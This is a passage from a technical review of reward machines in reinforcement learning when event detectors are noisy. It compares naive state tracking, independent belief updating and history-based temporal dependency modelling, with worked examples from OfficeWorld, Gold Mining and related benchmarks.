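| 0.001 | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

The last column matters because episodes in these grid environments are often limited to 500 steps, and an agent that explores slowly can use all of them.

False detections alone can also move the machine through an entire task. If a task has two stages, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per step, the machine has a 26% chance of passing through both within 100 steps on false detections. The chance of error grows with the number of propositions. In the coffee task, a false "coffee" advances the machine and a false "decoration" ends the episode. If both sensors have the same 0.01 rate, the probability of at least one of these errors within 100 steps is 87%.

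Parac and colleagues saw this build-up when they made the coffee, office and decoration sensors noisy at once. Their agents kept probabilities for the machine states instead of tracking naively, and an episode ended once the terminal states had a combined probability of at least 0.5. False progress added a little probability to the success state on each step, which ended episodes early. Agents with the correct, hand-written machine did worse than agents that had learned a machine from noisy data, because the learned machines added probability to the success state more slowly.

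The formula assumes that detection errors are independent from step to step. If the errors are instead fixed by location, as with the pyrite, an agent that stays where it is runs no additional risk. The risk then depends on how many different places it visits.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive usually makes the agent skip part of its task. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in a manufacturing system without a reward machine. A vision-language model planned a robot's next action from the current image alone. When an object slipped out of the gripper on the way, the image showed an empty gripper, just as it would after the robot put the object down. The planners consistently mistook the slip for a successful placement and moved on to the next subtask, which made later steps fail. None of the baseline systems completed that task.

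A false detection does the most damage when the reward machine cannot return to an earlier state. In a simple chain of subtasks, no transition leads backward, so no later observation can undo a false advance. A false advance into a terminal state is even worse because it ends the episode. Machines that choose between branches based on one label are also fragile. If a sign indicates which of several goals to pursue and the detector misreads it, the agent may carry out the wrong task without making any other mistake.

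A false negative usually delays the agent by making it repeat work it has already finished. If the agent can repeat an event and each attempt has an independent chance of detection, it needs 1/sensitivity attempts on average, or 1.25 for a sensitivity of 0.8. With a discount factor below 1, the delay reduces its return.

Some machines turn missed events into more serious errors, though:

- **The event happens only once.** If the agent uses up an object and the detector misses it, there may be nothing left to detect.
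- **Repeating the event changes the task.** In the cookie task, pressing the button a second time removes the cookie and makes a new one appear in a random room.
- **The machine draws a conclusion from absence.** In the same task, if the agent finds no cookie in one of the two possible rooms, the machine concludes that it is in the other. A missed cookie therefore sends the agent to the wrong place.
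- **The event is a violation.** A machine that misses a broken decoration or a red light carries on as if the agent had behaved well.

Real detectors make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) examined how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google vision-language model trained on robotics data, scored videos of real robots from 1 to 5. The model gave only a 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. It gave a perfect 5 to another robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the last frame showed the monkey still in the air. An agent that learns from such scores may be rewarded for failing at its task.

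### Measurements of brittleness

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well-trained agents perform when their labels become unreliable. In each environment, they gave ten agents a correct, hand-written reward machine and trained them on true labels, using Q-learning for reward machines, until the agents always succeeded. Then they tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps. At each step, they altered the label with a probability between 1% and 50%, replacing one of its events, picked at random, with an event drawn from the full list. If the draw returned the same event, they removed that event from the label.

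The two environments were CookieWorld, a version of the cookie task, and SymbolWorld. In SymbolWorld, a sign in one room shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow, and the agent has to go to the matching symbol in the correct room. Touching a wrong symbol ends the episode with a reward of −1.

Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, reports the same experiment and extends it in two ways. It adds Keys World, a task that takes a trained agent 65 steps, compared with 36 in CookieWorld and 19 in SymbolWorld. It also adds a type of noise that only removes events and never inserts false ones. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agents failed:

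| Environment | Change to the labels | 1% noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CookieWorld | mostly replaced | 1.7 | 15.8 | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| CookieWorld | removed | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Keys World | mostly replaced | 2.0 | 17.5 | 49.6 | 79.2 |
| Keys World | removed | 1.2 | 10.3 | 34.0 | 63.6 |
| SymbolWorld | mostly replaced | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| SymbolWorld | removed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

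(The Keys World rows are for agents trained with reward shaping, meaning extra rewards for progress through the machine. Without it, only one of the ten agents learned a usable policy.)

False events caused more failures than missing ones in every task. Replacing events was roughly five to ten times as harmful as removing them in CookieWorld, but the gap was much smaller in Keys World. The two types of noise slowed successful agents by similar amounts. With half the labels altered, successful CookieWorld episodes took 45 steps when Nodari replaced events and 43 when he removed them. Missing information therefore seems to cause most of the delay, while false information causes many of the failures.

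Most wrong labels did no lasting harm. A CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so with 10% noise about 98% of episodes contain at least one altered label, yet the agents succeeded in 84% of them. A false event changes the tracked state only if the current machine state has a transition for it. This also helps explain the good results in SymbolWorld, which has many more possible events, so a random replacement is seldom one that matters. But every SymbolWorld failure under this noise came from touching the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti point out that if noise changes the sign's label when the agent first reads it, the agent is bound to fail even if all later labels are correct.

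Tests with random noise therefore underestimate the damage a badly timed error can do. Nodari also tested deliberate tampering that hid selected events from the agent. This could do much more damage than random noise when it hid information the reward machine needed. Agents that could trigger the hidden event again often recovered from brief tampering, but not if it continued.

These agents had learned with true labels and had never needed to recover from a wrong machine state. In the bachelor's thesis *Reward Machines: Effects of Noisy Labelling Functions in Complex Grid Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, Andro Erdelez studied agents that learn with noisy labels from the start. Erdelez compared three algorithms, each with and without reward shaping: Q-learning over pairs of environment and machine states, Q-learning with counterfactual experiences, and a hierarchical method that learns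 a separate policy for each subtask. The experiments used OfficeWorld and Mordor, a new grid of the same size, with noise levels from 0% to 90% and 60 runs of 100,000 steps each.

In OfficeWorld, performance mostly fell gradually as noise increased. In the hardest Mordor task, it collapsed when noise rose from 0% to 10%, for every algorithm that had learned the task. The hierarchical method with reward shaping lost about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is optimal. In this task, the agent must collect a ring and a key, destroy the ring, free a companion and leave. With 10% noise, all five labels remain unchanged in only 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases, and a label that changes to "orc" ends the episode. Using counterfactual experiences gave the best results at almost all noise levels, even though each wrong label then affects the estimates for several machine states.

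Erdelez's results are hard to transfer to real sensors. The noise affected only cells where something was present, so empty cells never produced false detections and the accumulation described above could not occur. The rewards also came from a machine that took the altered labels as input, so the scores measure detector-based reward, which can differ from how often the agents completed the task.

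In the most recent measurements, Parac and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with ISA, an earlier method that learns a reward machine from labels and takes every label as correct. They set the probability that a detection was real to 1, 0.9 or 0.8, and made only the sensor for the first required event noisy, or both the coffee and mail sensors where those events could come in either order. With perfect sensors, ISA solved the coffee task, the coffee-and-mail task, and the task of visiting A to D. At 0.9 and 0.8, its performance dropped substantially on the coffee task and further on the coffee-and-mail task, and it failed to learn the A-to-D task. Its performance also fell on two tasks in WaterWorld, a continuous environment where the agent touches moving balls in a given order.

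With the coffee prior of 2/108, a sensor needs a sensitivity and specificity of 0.995 to keep the share of its detections that are wrong down to about 20%. Over a full episode of 500 steps away from the coffee machine, such a sensor still has about a 90% chance of producing at least one false detection. ISA's results therefore show how little noise is enough to cause trouble, but they do not isolate the effect of naive tracking. ISA also learned its machine from the wrong labels, so incorrect machines may have caused some of the damage.

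### When naive tracking is good enough

Naive tracking works if the detector is unlikely to produce a false positive over the length of the task. To keep the chance of a false advance below 5%, the false-positive rate per step must be below roughly 0.05/T, where T is the number of steps during which an error could move the machine. For 100 steps, this means a specificity of about 0.9995. Some detectors easily achieve this, such as a switch that closes when a door opens or a program that reads an object's position from a simulator.

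Agents can manage with less accurate detectors when tasks are short. With 1% noise, the SymbolWorld agents failed in fewer than one episode in a thousand. On long tasks, even methods that take uncertainty into account can fail. Parac and colleagues had agents visit increasingly long sequences of places, using sensors whose detections were real with probability 0.8. The agents did well with up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five. The probability that all the detections in a sequence are real falls from 0.8³ = 51% for three places to 0.8⁵ = 33% for five.

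The agent may also learn to avoid the detector's mistakes. In Gold Mining, the naive robot's labels are correct everywhere in the right-hand column. If it digs there, its tracked state is always right, and it can learn from true rewards during training that digging there is rewarded and digging in the pyrite cell is not. This works only if the errors stay in the same place, a reliable alternative is within reach, and the training signal exposes the mistakes. A robot rewarded according to the same faulty labels has no reason to walk further. An agent can also learn to go where its detector cannot see, as the naive agent in Traffic Light did when it reversed through the red light.

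## Tracking a probability for each machine state

Naive tracking ignores the detector's uncertainty, so it updates the tracked state in the same way whether a detection is certain or has a 0.65 probability of being real. Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps this uncertainty by storing a belief ũ, which gives a probability to each machine state. After every step, the agent moves some of that probability along the machine's transitions. Li and colleagues named the method, and other researchers use the same calculation under different names.

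### From detections to a belief

The update has three steps:

1. For each proposition l, the detector supplies a probability p_l that l holds. With simple sensors like those in OfficeWorld, Bayes' rule turns each reading into such a probability.
2. The agent computes the probability of each label σ. It multiplies p_l for every proposition in σ by 1 − p_l for every proposition outside it: P(σ) = Π_{l∈σ} p_l × Π_{l∉σ} (1 − p_l).
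3. The agent adds up every way of reaching each machine state u: ũ_t(u) = Σ_{u′} Σ_σ ũ_{t−1}(u′) P(σ) 1[δ_u(u′, σ) = u].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the label σ takes the machine from u′ to u, and 0 otherwise. If the detector is certain of every proposition, only one label has a probability above 0, and IBU gives the same result as naive tracking.

Parac and colleagues work through the update for the coffee task. The coffee and office sensors both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, and "decoration" has probability 0 throughout. The belief gives the probabilities of u₀ (no coffee), u₁ (coffee), u_A (success) and u_R (failure), in that order. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), where neither sensor fires. The probability of coffee is then 0.0002 and that of the office is 0.0001, so the belief is (0.9998, 0.0002, 0, 0).

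The agent then moves left onto the coffee machine and the coffee sensor fires. The probability of coffee is now 0.6513, while the office stays at 0.0001. Each combination of a previous state and a label contributes to one entry of the new belief:

| Previous state | Label | Next state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | { } or {office} | u₀ | 0.9998 × 0.3487 = 0.3486 |
| u₀ | {coffee} | u₁ | 0.9998 × 0.6512 = 0.6511 |
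| u₀ | {coffee, office} | u_A | 0.9998 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.0001 |
| u₁ | { } or {coffee} | u₁ | 0.0002 × 0.9999 = 0.0002 |
| u₁ | {office} or {coffee, office} | u_A | 0.0002 × 0.0001 ≈ 0 |

Adding the contributions for each next state gives (0.3486, 0.6513, 0.0001, 0).

Suppose the agent now walks to the office and both sensors give correct readings all the way. An office detection is real with probability 0.481, so the belief in u_A rises only to about 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31, although the agent has finished the task. If the coffee detection had been false, the same readings would have produced the same belief, but the true state would have been u₀. Naive tracking would have recorded success in both cases.

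### How the policy uses the belief

With IBU, the policy takes as input the environment state s and the belief ũ, a list with one probability per machine state. Parac and colleagues use a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units, which outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. They train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. An earlier version of their method stored its estimates in a table, so they had to round the beliefs to a limited set of values.

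For Gold Mining, Li and colleagues use a simpler formula. The agent estimates the return of action a in a given cell as

Q(cell, ũ, m, a) = Σ_u ũ(u) [Q₁(u) + Q₂(cell, u, a) + (1/6) Σ_i Q₃(cell, u, m_i, a)]

where m₁ to m₆ record whether the robot has already dug in each of the six suspect cells. The estimate is an average over the machine states, weighted by the belief. If the robot is certain of its machine state, only the estimate for that state remains. As the belief in u₁ (the robot has gold) grows, going to the depot looks better, and at some point it looks better than further digging. A belief that is too high can therefore send the robot to the depot too early.

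### Independence between propositions

Multiplying the probabilities of separate propositions is correct only if the propositions are independent given the sensor readings. Parac and colleagues explicitly assume this, but IBU does not require it. In Li and colleagues' definition, the detector gives a probability for each complete label, so it can account for two propositions that always or never occur together.

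The assumption causes a small error in the coffee example. The coffee machines and the office are in different cells, so the label {coffee, office} never occurs. The product still gives it a probability of 0.00007, which accounts for almost all of the belief in u_A. The error grows when more sensors are noisy. When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors noisy at once, some episodes ended too early, which they attribute to belief leaking directly from u₀ to u_A.

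*RM-VLM* modifies IBU to take such links into account. Its detector returns a set σ̃ of detected propositions, and a language model supplies a prior P(σ | u), the probability of each true label σ when the machine is in state u. The method then computes, for every pair of machine states,

C[u, u′, σ̃] = Σ_σ P(σ | u) 1[δ_u(u, σ) = u′] P(σ̃ | σ)

where P(σ̃ | σ) follows from the detector's error rates. The new belief in u′ is proportional to Σ_u ũ_{t−1}(u) C[u, u′, σ̃], and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

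The rescaling lets a detection change the agent's belief about the past. Take a drawer that the agent must unlock before it can open it, with machine states for "locked", "unlocked" and "open". Suppose the agent gives "locked" and "unlocked" a probability of 0.5 each. An unlocked drawer has a 0.2 chance of being open at the next step, and a locked one has no chance. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and it now reports that the drawer is open. Ignoring all other propositions, the three states get these weights:

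- locked: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- unlocked: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02
- open: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09

After rescaling, the belief is (0.185, 0.148, 0.667). The probability of "locked" has dropped from 0.5 to 0.185, although the agent has no new reading from the lock. *RM-VLM* still treats the detector's errors in successive images as independent.

### Reducing the cost

With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, and the sum in IBU has a term for every combination of a label and a previous machine state. OfficeWorld has eight propositions, so the sum for the four-state coffee machine has 256 × 4 = 1,024 terms per step. With 20 propositions, there are more than a million labels.

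The agent can leave out any proposition that the machine never uses. If the propositions are independent, the probabilities of all truth-value combinations of the unused ones add up to 1 and drop out of the sum. The coffee machine uses only coffee, office and decoration, which reduces the 256 labels to 8.

A stronger simplification is to assume that exactly one proposition holds at each step, with an extra proposition for "nothing here". The number of terms then grows in proportion to n. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They point out that it loses no generality, because every set of propositions can be treated as a single symbol. But this makes the number of symbols exponential in n again, so the assumption reduces the number of terms only in environments where events do not coincide.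 In one of their two test environments, they ensured that the coloured zones the agent visits never overlap.

Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, avoid listing the labels. The arrows of a machine carry logical formulas, so the agent only has to know how likely each formula is to be true. Their example is a machine that monitors a driver, using the propositions "tired", "blocked" (the road is blocked) and "fast". For one image, the detector gives these propositions probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. One arrow carries the formula "not fast, and tired or blocked". Three of the eight labels satisfy it:

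- {tired}: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- {blocked}: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- {tired, blocked}: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

The total, 0.344, is called a weighted model count, and computing one can take exponential time. A program can first convert the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, such as 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), which also equals 0.344. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains that this conversion does most of the computation once, in advance, so each later evaluation takes little computation. The conversion can still be slow for complicated formulas, and the circuits can be large.

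*Time to Reason* (2026) uses the same design as a baseline and converts only the formulas on the arrows. Putting the machine states into the circuit as well can be inefficient for large automata. In Manginas and colleagues' tests on sequences of 30 images, training took 1.7 to 3.8 minutes, compared with 32 to 87 minutes for an earlier system that used degrees of truth instead of probabilities.

### The machine as a probabilistic automaton

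The probabilities of the labels do not depend on the old belief, so the agent can add them up first. The result is a matrix T, whose entry in row u′ and column u is the probability that the new label takes the machine from u′ to u. The update is then a single multiplication, ũ_t = ũ_{t−1}T, with the belief written as a row of numbers. For the coffee detection, T is:

| From | To u₀ | To u₁ | To u_A | To u_R |
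|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0.3487 | 0.6512 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| u₁ | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| u_A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u_R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, because every label takes the machine from a given state to exactly one next state. The new belief therefore adds up to 1 without rescaling.

Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, in *Visual Reward Machines*, and Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, build their methods on this form. They assume one symbol per step. In a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, for example, the symbols are "pickaxe", "gem", "door", "lava" and "empty cell". Each symbol i has its own matrix M[i], and the detector gives it a probability p_t[i]. The belief q_t and the predicted reward r_t are

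q_t = Σ_i p_t[i] (q_{t−1} M[i])

r_t = q_t M_r

The machine is a Moore machine because its reward depends on the state rather than the transition. The matrix M_r gives the probability of each possible reward in each state, so r_t is also a list of probabilities.

For an ordinary reward machine, every row of M[i] contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and the formula for q_t is the same as in IBU. Umili and colleagues also allow values between 0 and 1, which makes the machine a probabilistic automaton that can move to several states with given probabilities even when the symbol is certain. This is useful when the machine is unknown and an algorithm has to learn it by adjusting the entries gradually, as in the follow-up *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025). To obtain a deterministic machine, Umili and colleagues compute each row by dividing arbitrary numbers by a temperature between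 0 and 1 and applying a softmax function, which turns the results into probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, each row approaches a single 1 with zeros elsewhere.

The matrix form also makes the update differentiable, so a small change in the detector's output causes a small, computable change in the belief. Under naive tracking with a cut-off of 0.5, the tracked state stays the same when the probability of coffee rises from 0.40 to 0.49, then switches when it rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Under IBU, each increase of 0.01 in the probability of coffee raises the belief in u₁ by about 0.01 in the coffee example. An algorithm can therefore compute how an error in the predicted reward depends on the detector's output at any earlier step.

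Pannacci and colleagues extend Neural Reward Machines to many tasks at once. Each task is an LTL formula with its own machine, and all the machines share one detector. Their method uses the probabilities only while the detector is learning. When the agent acts, it takes the most likely symbol as true and rewrites the formula to describe what remains to be done, which amounts to naive tracking. On the tasks that an agent given the true labels could learn, their agent did nearly as well with a detector that was more than 95% accurate.

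### Independence over time

IBU also assumes that labels at different steps are independent. Manginas and colleagues prove that the belief in a machine state equals the total probability of all label sequences that lead to that state. Under the independence assumption, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its labels.

In Gold Mining, this product is wrong whenever the robot digs in the same cell twice. For example, the robot assigns a 0.3 probability of gold to one pyrite cell. It does not know what the cell holds, but the contents are fixed, so either every dig there produces gold or none does.

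| First dig | Second dig | Machine state | Probability under IBU | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold | gold | u₁ | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| gold | no gold | u₁ | 0.21 | 0 |
| no gold | gold | u₁ | 0.21 | 0 |
| no gold | no gold | u₀ | 0.49 | 0.7 |

After two digs, IBU gives a belief of 0.51 that the robot has gold. Given what the robot knows, the correct probability is still 0.3. After k digs, the belief under IBU is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

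| Digs in the same cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief under IBU | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Correct belief | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Five digs in this worthless cell produce a higher belief than one dig in the right-hand column, where the robot assigns gold a probability of 0.8. The robot also loses little by digging repeatedly, because the penalty of 0.02 applies only to moves. An agent can even inflate its belief by waiting, as happens in Kitchen.

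IBU can also underestimate the probability. If the machine required two chunks of gold, IBU would give a belief of 0.3² = 0.09 after two digs in this cell, but the correct probability would be 0.3.

The same calculation is exact if the event occurs independently on each visit, as in Ding and colleagues' model. If their robot could not see which propositions hold, and an event occurred with probability 0.3 on each visit, the probability that the event had occurred at least once in two visits would be 0.51.

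One can find the general conditions by writing out the correct belief. Let u′ be the previous machine state and σ the label of the latest step. Then

Pr(u_t = u | h_t) = Σ_{u′} Σ_σ 1[δ_u(u′, σ) = u] Pr(u′ | h_t) Pr(σ | u′, h_t)

IBU replaces Pr(u′ | h_t) with the old belief, which the agent formed before the latest observation. It also replaces Pr(σ | u′, h_t) with the detector's probability for σ, which is the same for every u′. With accurate inputs, the update is therefore exact if the latest observation adds no information about the previous machine state and knowing that state would not help to predict the new label. Gold Mining violates the second condition. The next dig in a cell is certain to produce gold if the robot's first dig there put the machine in u₁, and certain to fail if the machine stayed in u₀.

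This problem remains even when sensor errors are independent from step to step, because the true labels can still depend on each other. Suppose an agent in OfficeWorld stays at cell (4, 6) for 500 steps and its coffee sensor never fires. IBU adds a probability of about 0.0002 at each step, so its belief that the agent has coffee rises to about 9%. But each step without a firing is further evidence that the same cell does not contain a coffee machine, so the correct probability falls towards 0.

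### Consistency and evidence that arrives too late

Like naive tracking, IBU is consistent when the agent observes the environment state, meaning that it outputs the correct belief if the detector is ideal. An ideal detector gives the true label a probability of 1, so the belief starts out certain and correct and stays that way after each update. Consistency does not limit how wrong the belief can be with an imperfect detector, so IBU can fail in Gold Mining with the robot's actual detector even though an ideal one would correct the belief.

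Under partial observability, IBU is not consistent in general either. In the two-state environment where naive tracking fails, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if proposition A, "the hidden state is s⁰", holds, and the correct belief is 0.5 for each machine state. The correct probability of A is also 0.5 at every step, but if the detector outputs this value, IBU's belief in u₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875. IBU can keep the belief at 0.5 only if the detector outputs 0.5 at the first step and 0, an incorrect probability, at every later step.

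Li and colleagues change the observations to make IBU fail. At each step, the agent is equally likely to see an observation that identifies the hidden state or the uninformative observation o. Suppose it sees only o at first, so the correct belief after the first update is 0.5 for each machine state, and then sees the observation that identifies s¹. This observation implies that A was never true and that the machine never left u₀, so the correct belief in u₁ is 0. But IBU has already given u₁ a probability of 0.5, and the machine has no arrow out of u₁, so IBU's belief in u₁ stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the detector outputs.

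IBU moves probability only along the machine's transitions. It can lower its belief in a state if the machine might have left that state, but not if new evidence shows that the machine was never there. Most task machines have few transitions that lead backward, so a mistaken belief that the task has progressed tends to be permanent.

The coffee task also has this problem. Suppose the agent's coffee detection was false, and the office sensor fires when the agent reaches the office. The belief in u_A is then 0.31. Since the episode continues, the agent could conclude that it has not succeeded. But Parac and colleagues' update uses only the sensor probabilities, so the belief stays at 0.31. If the agent leaves the office and returns, a second office detection raises the belief to about 0.48, and a third raises it to 0.56. Their algorithm ends the episode at 0.5, so the episode ends even though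 the agent still has no coffee.

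## Correcting for errors that repeat over time

IBU treats every detection as independent evidence. Real detectors tend to repeat a mistake for the same cell, object or viewpoint, so an agent that looks again may become more confident without learning anything. A better tracker has to account for how detections are related. It can ignore repeated visits, learn the relations from whole histories, or follow hand-written rules.

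### Why detectors repeat their mistakes

A detector's output depends on the whole scene, and most of the scene stays the same from one moment to the next. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) studied a robot that maps the doors and signs in a building. If the robot stands still in front of a static scene, successive images differ only by sensor noise, so images after the first few add almost no information. The readings would be independent given everything in the scene that affects the detector, such as whether a door is made of reflective glass or solid oak. The robot doesn't have this information, so one wrong reading makes the same wrong reading more likely next time.

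Data from *RM-VLM* suggest that most of a vision-language model's mistakes on images of a simulated robot arm depend on what the image shows, so they will return whenever the robot sees a similar image. The model labelled images of the arm beside a drawer and a sliding window. It reported an open drawer in about 33% of the images where the drawer was closed, and a fully open window in about 30% of the images where the window was not fully open. These rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the model's labels from the images. If the mistakes had been random, the network could not have predicted them and would mostly have left them out. Instead, it had false-positive rates of about 25% for the drawer and 30% for the window. In GeoGrid, a simple grid of coloured shapes, the vision-language model made few mistakes and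 the network reproduced almost none of them, as one would expect of random errors.

The true labels can also be related over time. In Kitchen, an undone chore stays undone until the robot does it, so the probability that it was already done at the start should remain 1/3 while the robot waits in the foyer. Under IBU, however, the belief that a given chore was done at some point is 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps, or 0.98 after ten.

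### Two readings of one cell

Suppose an agent in OfficeWorld does not know where the coffee machines are. It enters a cell that holds one with probability 2/108, and its coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. The sensor fires, which raises the probability of coffee to 0.651. The agent stays in the cell and takes a second reading. The probability that it has reached a coffee machine now depends on how the two readings are related:

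| Assumption | Sensor fires twice | Sensor fires, then stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The cell's contents are fixed and the sensor repeats its first reading | 0.651 | cannot happen |
| The cell's contents are fixed and the sensor's errors are fresh each time | 0.995 | 0.0185 |
| IBU | 0.878 | 0.651 |

If the sensor repeats itself, the second reading contains no information, so the probability stays at 0.651.

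If the errors in each reading are independent, the calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of coffee start at 2 to 106. A positive reading is 99 times as likely with coffee as without it (0.99/0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 99. Two positive readings give odds of 19,602 to 106, or a probability of 0.995. A negative reading divides the odds by 99, so a positive reading followed by a negative one returns the probability to its starting value, 2/108 = 0.0185.

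IBU gives different answers because, as Parac and colleagues point out, they do not update their sensor model as new information arrives. The second reading therefore starts again from the prior of 2/108. Each positive reading has a 0.349 chance of being false, and IBU multiplies these chances, so two positive readings give a belief of 1 − 0.349² = 0.878. A negative second reading gives a 0.0002 probability of coffee at that step but does not lower the belief from the first step, which stays at 0.651. These answers would be correct if the contents of the cell were redrawn before every reading.

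IBU's belief after two positive readings is therefore too high if the sensor repeats its errors and too low if its errors are independent. It would be about right if the second reading copied the first a quarter of the time and was independent otherwise. Even then, IBU's belief would be wrong after a positive reading followed by a negative one. Because the readings differ, the second cannot be a copy, so the correct belief is 0.0185 however often the sensor copies its earlier reading. No single adjustment to the detector's probabilities can fix both cases.

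### Updating only on the first visit

The simplest remedy is to update the belief only the first time the agent tests a place. In Gold Mining, the robot ignores repeat digs in the same cell. Suppose it assigns a 0.3 probability of gold to a cell that contains pyrite. After five digs there, its belief that it has found gold is still 0.3. If it then digs in a new cell to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86.

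Li and colleagues tested this rule in 2022 as "Belief Updating+", which they described as belief updating with the correct dependencies supplied by hand. The rule works in Gold Mining because the robot can identify each cell, the contents of a cell never change, and only one kind of event needs correcting, but each of these conditions can fail in other tasks.

Skipping later visits fails in tasks where order matters. Suppose an agent passes through the office before it has coffee, then fetches coffee and returns. The first visit has no effect on the machine, and the second completes the task. A tracker that ignores the second visit never records the success. An exact method would keep a joint belief over machine states and maps of the environment, so it could reuse what it knows about a cell without counting the same evidence twice. In Gold Mining, this requires storing 64 maps × 2 machine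 states = 128 probabilities. With twenty uncertain cells, the number of maps exceeds a million.

The rule also discards useful evidence. If the coffee sensor's errors are independent between readings, a second reading could raise the probability to 0.995 or lower it to 0.0185, but first-visit updating leaves it at 0.651. The method in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) avoids this loss by keeping a belief about the labelling function and updating it with Bayes' rule as the agent makes observations. The policy receives the updated belief only when it differs significantly from the old one.

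The hardest condition to meet outside small grids is recognising a repeated visit. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so every image counts as a first visit and the method reduces to IBU. Li and colleagues note that in an infinite state space, the labels of "similar" states may be related in arbitrary ways, so the agent would need to know which states are similar and how closely their labels agree.

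Velez and colleagues used distance as the measure of similarity. In their simpler model, a reading taken at a distance d from the nearest earlier one is independent of it with probability d/3, where d is in metres, and fully independent from 3 metres on. Otherwise it repeats the earlier reading. The new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = (d/3) × (belief if the reading is fresh) + (1 − d/3) × (old belief)

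With the coffee sensor's numbers, a second positive reading from the same spot leaves the belief at 0.651. A second positive reading taken one metre from the first spot raises it to 0.995/3 + 0.651 × 2/3 = 0.766, and one taken three metres away raises it to 0.995. Velez and colleagues chose the 3-metre limit by experiment. Their second model learns from labelled images how quickly the relation between readings weakens as the robot moves.

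Distance can account for repeated errors about a door seen from several angles, but not for every shared cause of error. In Gold Mining, the robot mistakes both pyrite cells for gold because they look like gold, and it would do so however far apart they were. When a proposition can change, as in Traffic Light, a label from a place the agent has already visited can also carry new information, which the agent should not ignore.

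### Predicting the belief from the whole history

Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) avoids describing these relations by hand. It trains a detector M : H → ΔU, where ΔU is the set of probability distributions over the machine states. The detector maps the whole history h_t directly to the belief, without a separate update rule.

Li and colleagues first proposed the method in 2022 under the name Reward Machine State Modelling. A recurrent neural network g reads the history of observations and actions one step at a time and outputs a probability for each machine state. The training data consist of histories together with the true machine state at every step. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all N steps in the data:

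loss = −(1/N) Σ log g(u_t | h_t)

The loss is large when the network gives a low probability to the true state. To see why this leads to correct beliefs, suppose the robot trains in many different mines, and 30% of the cells with a certain appearance hold gold. After two digs in such a cell, the true machine state is u₁ in 30% of the histories and u₀ in 70%. If the network outputs IBU's belief of 0.51 for u₁, its average loss on these histories is −0.3 ln 0.51 − 0.7 ln 0.49 = 0.701. If it outputs 0.3, the loss is 0.611, the lowest possible. The network can learn this without any explicit information about how the two digs are related, because the true states in the data already reflect it.

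The same training would give the right answer for the coffee cell whether the sensor repeats its readings or makes independent errors. Among histories with two positive readings, 65.1% end with the agent at a coffee machine if the sensor repeats its readings, compared with 99.5% if its errors are independent. TDM can also lower its belief that the agent has made progress, because it computes each belief from the full history and does not have to move probability along the machine's transitions. When a negative reading indicates that an earlier detection was probably false, the belief in u₁ can fall from 0.651 to 0.0185.

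TDM is consistent in every environment, including partially observable ones. Li and colleagues prove this in one line: the correct belief Pr(u_t | h_t) is a function of h_t, so M(h_t) can be set to Pr(u_t | h_t). Naive tracking and IBU lack this guarantee because their update rules can produce a wrong belief even from the best detector's output. TDM has no update rule, but this also makes its guarantee weak. The proof shows that a correct M exists, but not how much data is needed to train a good one.

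TDM needs a lot of labelled data. For each of their three larger environments, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes from an agent acting at random. This gave 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching, where a robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. Each step must be labelled with the true machine state, so the true labelling function must be available during training, in a simulator or through human annotation, but not afterwards.

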